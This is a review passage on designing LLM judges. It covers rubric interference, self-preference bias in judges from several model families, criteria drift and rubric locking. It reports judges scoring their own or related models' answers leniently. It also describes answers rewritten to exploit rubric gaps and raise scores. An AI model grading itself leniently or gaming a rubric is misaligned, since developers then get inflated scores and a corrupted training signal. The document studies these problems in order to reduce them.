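Grading a long checklist in one call takes less computation than grading each item separately, but the items can affect one another's verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own checklist. Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict both ways on 89% of items, but every item matched in only 36% of conversations. Occasional changes scattered across long checklists would produce this pattern. If each of ten items independently had an 11% chance of changing, only about 30% of conversations would have no changes. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeating an identical call gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

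Retraining the judges to give the same verdicts when grading jointly as when grading separately raised Qwen3-8B's share of full matches on scientific questions from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B's share on HealthBench was 36% after retraining. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both settings.

Li and colleagues found a clearer reason to grade each criterion separately. In role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults, judges that checked all the criteria together reported no more than about 15, even when there were more. Judges that checked one criterion at a time had no such limit, but they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. Separate grading may therefore miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

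### Judges grading their own family

AI judges can favour answers that they or closely related models wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective rubric items prevent this. They used items that a program could check, such as whether an answer follows a formatting rule like "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a particular test.

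The study measured how often each judge marked an item as passed when the answer had failed it. It divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient towards itself. On formatting rules, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of these differences could be due to chance. On code, most judges were clearly more lenient towards themselves. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 made few errors overall (it judged 97% of items correctly). The results were similar for answers from models in the judge's own family.

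GPT-5 writes better code than most of the others, so its mistakes may simply be harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Another explanation is that a model may misread a problem the same way when writing code and when checking it. The judge would then pass its own mistake without any preference for its own work, though the developer would get an inflated score either way.

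On HealthBench, where many items are matters of opinion, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its usual strictness would predict, and the smallest Gemma model scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The Llama judges showed no such bias. These figures rely on a majority vote of five models as the reference, because no program could determine the correct verdicts. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards themselves on items that describe a fault, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

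In a comparison of methods on the formatting rules, self-preference was worst in pairwise grading, where the judge compares its own answer directly with another. It was milder with rubrics, and about as mild when the judge gave one overall score. Grading items one at a time, the remedy for interference between them, made self-preference slightly worse than grading them together. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it, and was at least as accurate as its members.

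### What the rubric leaves out

A rubric directs a judge's attention to its criteria, so the judge can miss a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Li and colleagues had a model alter stories to exploit gaps in the scoring criteria. Five judges then raised their scores by at least half a point for 15% to 29% of the stories, compared with 4% to 19% without the alterations. In role-play dialogues, where the rubric deducted points for specific faults, the alterations had little effect on the scores from the three non-reasoning judges but still raised the scores from both reasoning models.

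In their larger set of 1,056 pairs, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the weaker answer to appeal to the rubric. All six judges were then less accurate with the rubric than without it, by at most 2.2 points. On ordinary answers, the rubric had slightly helped most judges. Training a model on rubric scores also rewards it for writing answers that appeal to the rubric.

### Writing criteria first and locking them

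People can bend criteria to suit a candidate they have already seen, and an AI judge's rubric could be bent in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe some rubrics that are based on the instruction alone and others that a model writes to bring out the differences between particular answers. The second kind may fit the answers better, but it also allows an irrelevant feature of one answer to become a criterion.

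No experiment described here tested whether a judge is less biased when it writes its own criteria before reading the answers. Li and colleagues tested rubrics written by a model, but they compared having a rubric with having none, so they did not test when the judge should write it.

Some evidence suggests that an AI judge agrees better with human scores when its rubric is locked, meaning that the judge uses one fixed version for every text. When Hong and colleagues removed this step from RULERS and let the judge interpret the original rubric afresh each time, agreement fell by between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the kind of text. Each fall is small enough to be due to chance, but agreement fell on all four kinds. The complete method gave fairly stable results when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed its criteria.

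Locking therefore seems to reduce the influence of a rubric's wording. The experiment did not measure whether locking also reduces self-preference or the appeal of an assertive tone. Locking can't remove a judge's preference for the last score in a list, because the judge sees the same list for every text. It also preserves any gaps in the original rubric.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, show why people find it hard to write a complete rubric in advance. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models set up automatic grading for a model that picked out names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs,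 they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for people revising their criteria after reading outputs. Someone who discovers an unforeseen fault has a good reason to add a criterion, but someone who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may be fitting the standard to the output. Locking the rubric before reading any outputs would prevent both kinds of revision. The study shows that people revise their criteria, but not how often the revisions are justified, because it didn't measure whether the new criteria were better.

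A compromise is to draft the rubric, grade a sample of answers, revise the rubric and then lock it. The developer would then grade a fresh set of answers with the final version, since the rubric may suit the sample too well. The sample needs regrading too, because graders may stick to their earlier decisions. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent.

### Matching the method to the task

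The evidence favours different combinations for different tasks. No experiment has tested every combination in the table, and several are supported by only one or two studies.

| Task | Method | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check length, required words or whether code passes a test | A program instead of a judge | Have a person confirm that the program tests the right thing |
| Check instructions or facts when style could mislead | Pointwise scores, or separate analyses followed by a comparison | Rewrite some answers in another tone and see whether the verdict changes |
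| Predict which of two ordinary answers people would prefer | Pairwise grading with ties allowed | Use both orders, repeat close cases and include judges from other model families |
| Grade a long checklist | One item per call | Use several model families and include some faultless answers to count false alarms |
| Score essays or reports on a scale | A locked checklist adjusted to human scores | Average over three to five orders of scores and criteria |
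| Grade a new kind of output | A rubric that people revise on a sample and then lock | Regrade the sample and test the rubric on fresh answers |

In theory, pointwise grading should also keep a decoy from influencing the result. The experiments on style and third answers are consistent with this, but none of them used a decoy.

The number of model calls required limits how many checks a developer can combine. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an open-source tool that makes a separate call for each judge on each criterion and can shuffle the options. Three judges and ten criteria take 30 calls per answer, and five shuffled orders would raise that to 150. In pairwise grading, the number of calls grows quickly with the number of answers, and comparing ten answers in both orders takes 90 calls for each judge.

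Pombal and colleagues had an AI judge make each pairwise comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if it picked different winners. To save calls to the judge, developers could start the same way and add more runs, or a human grader, only where a tie would affect which model to release.
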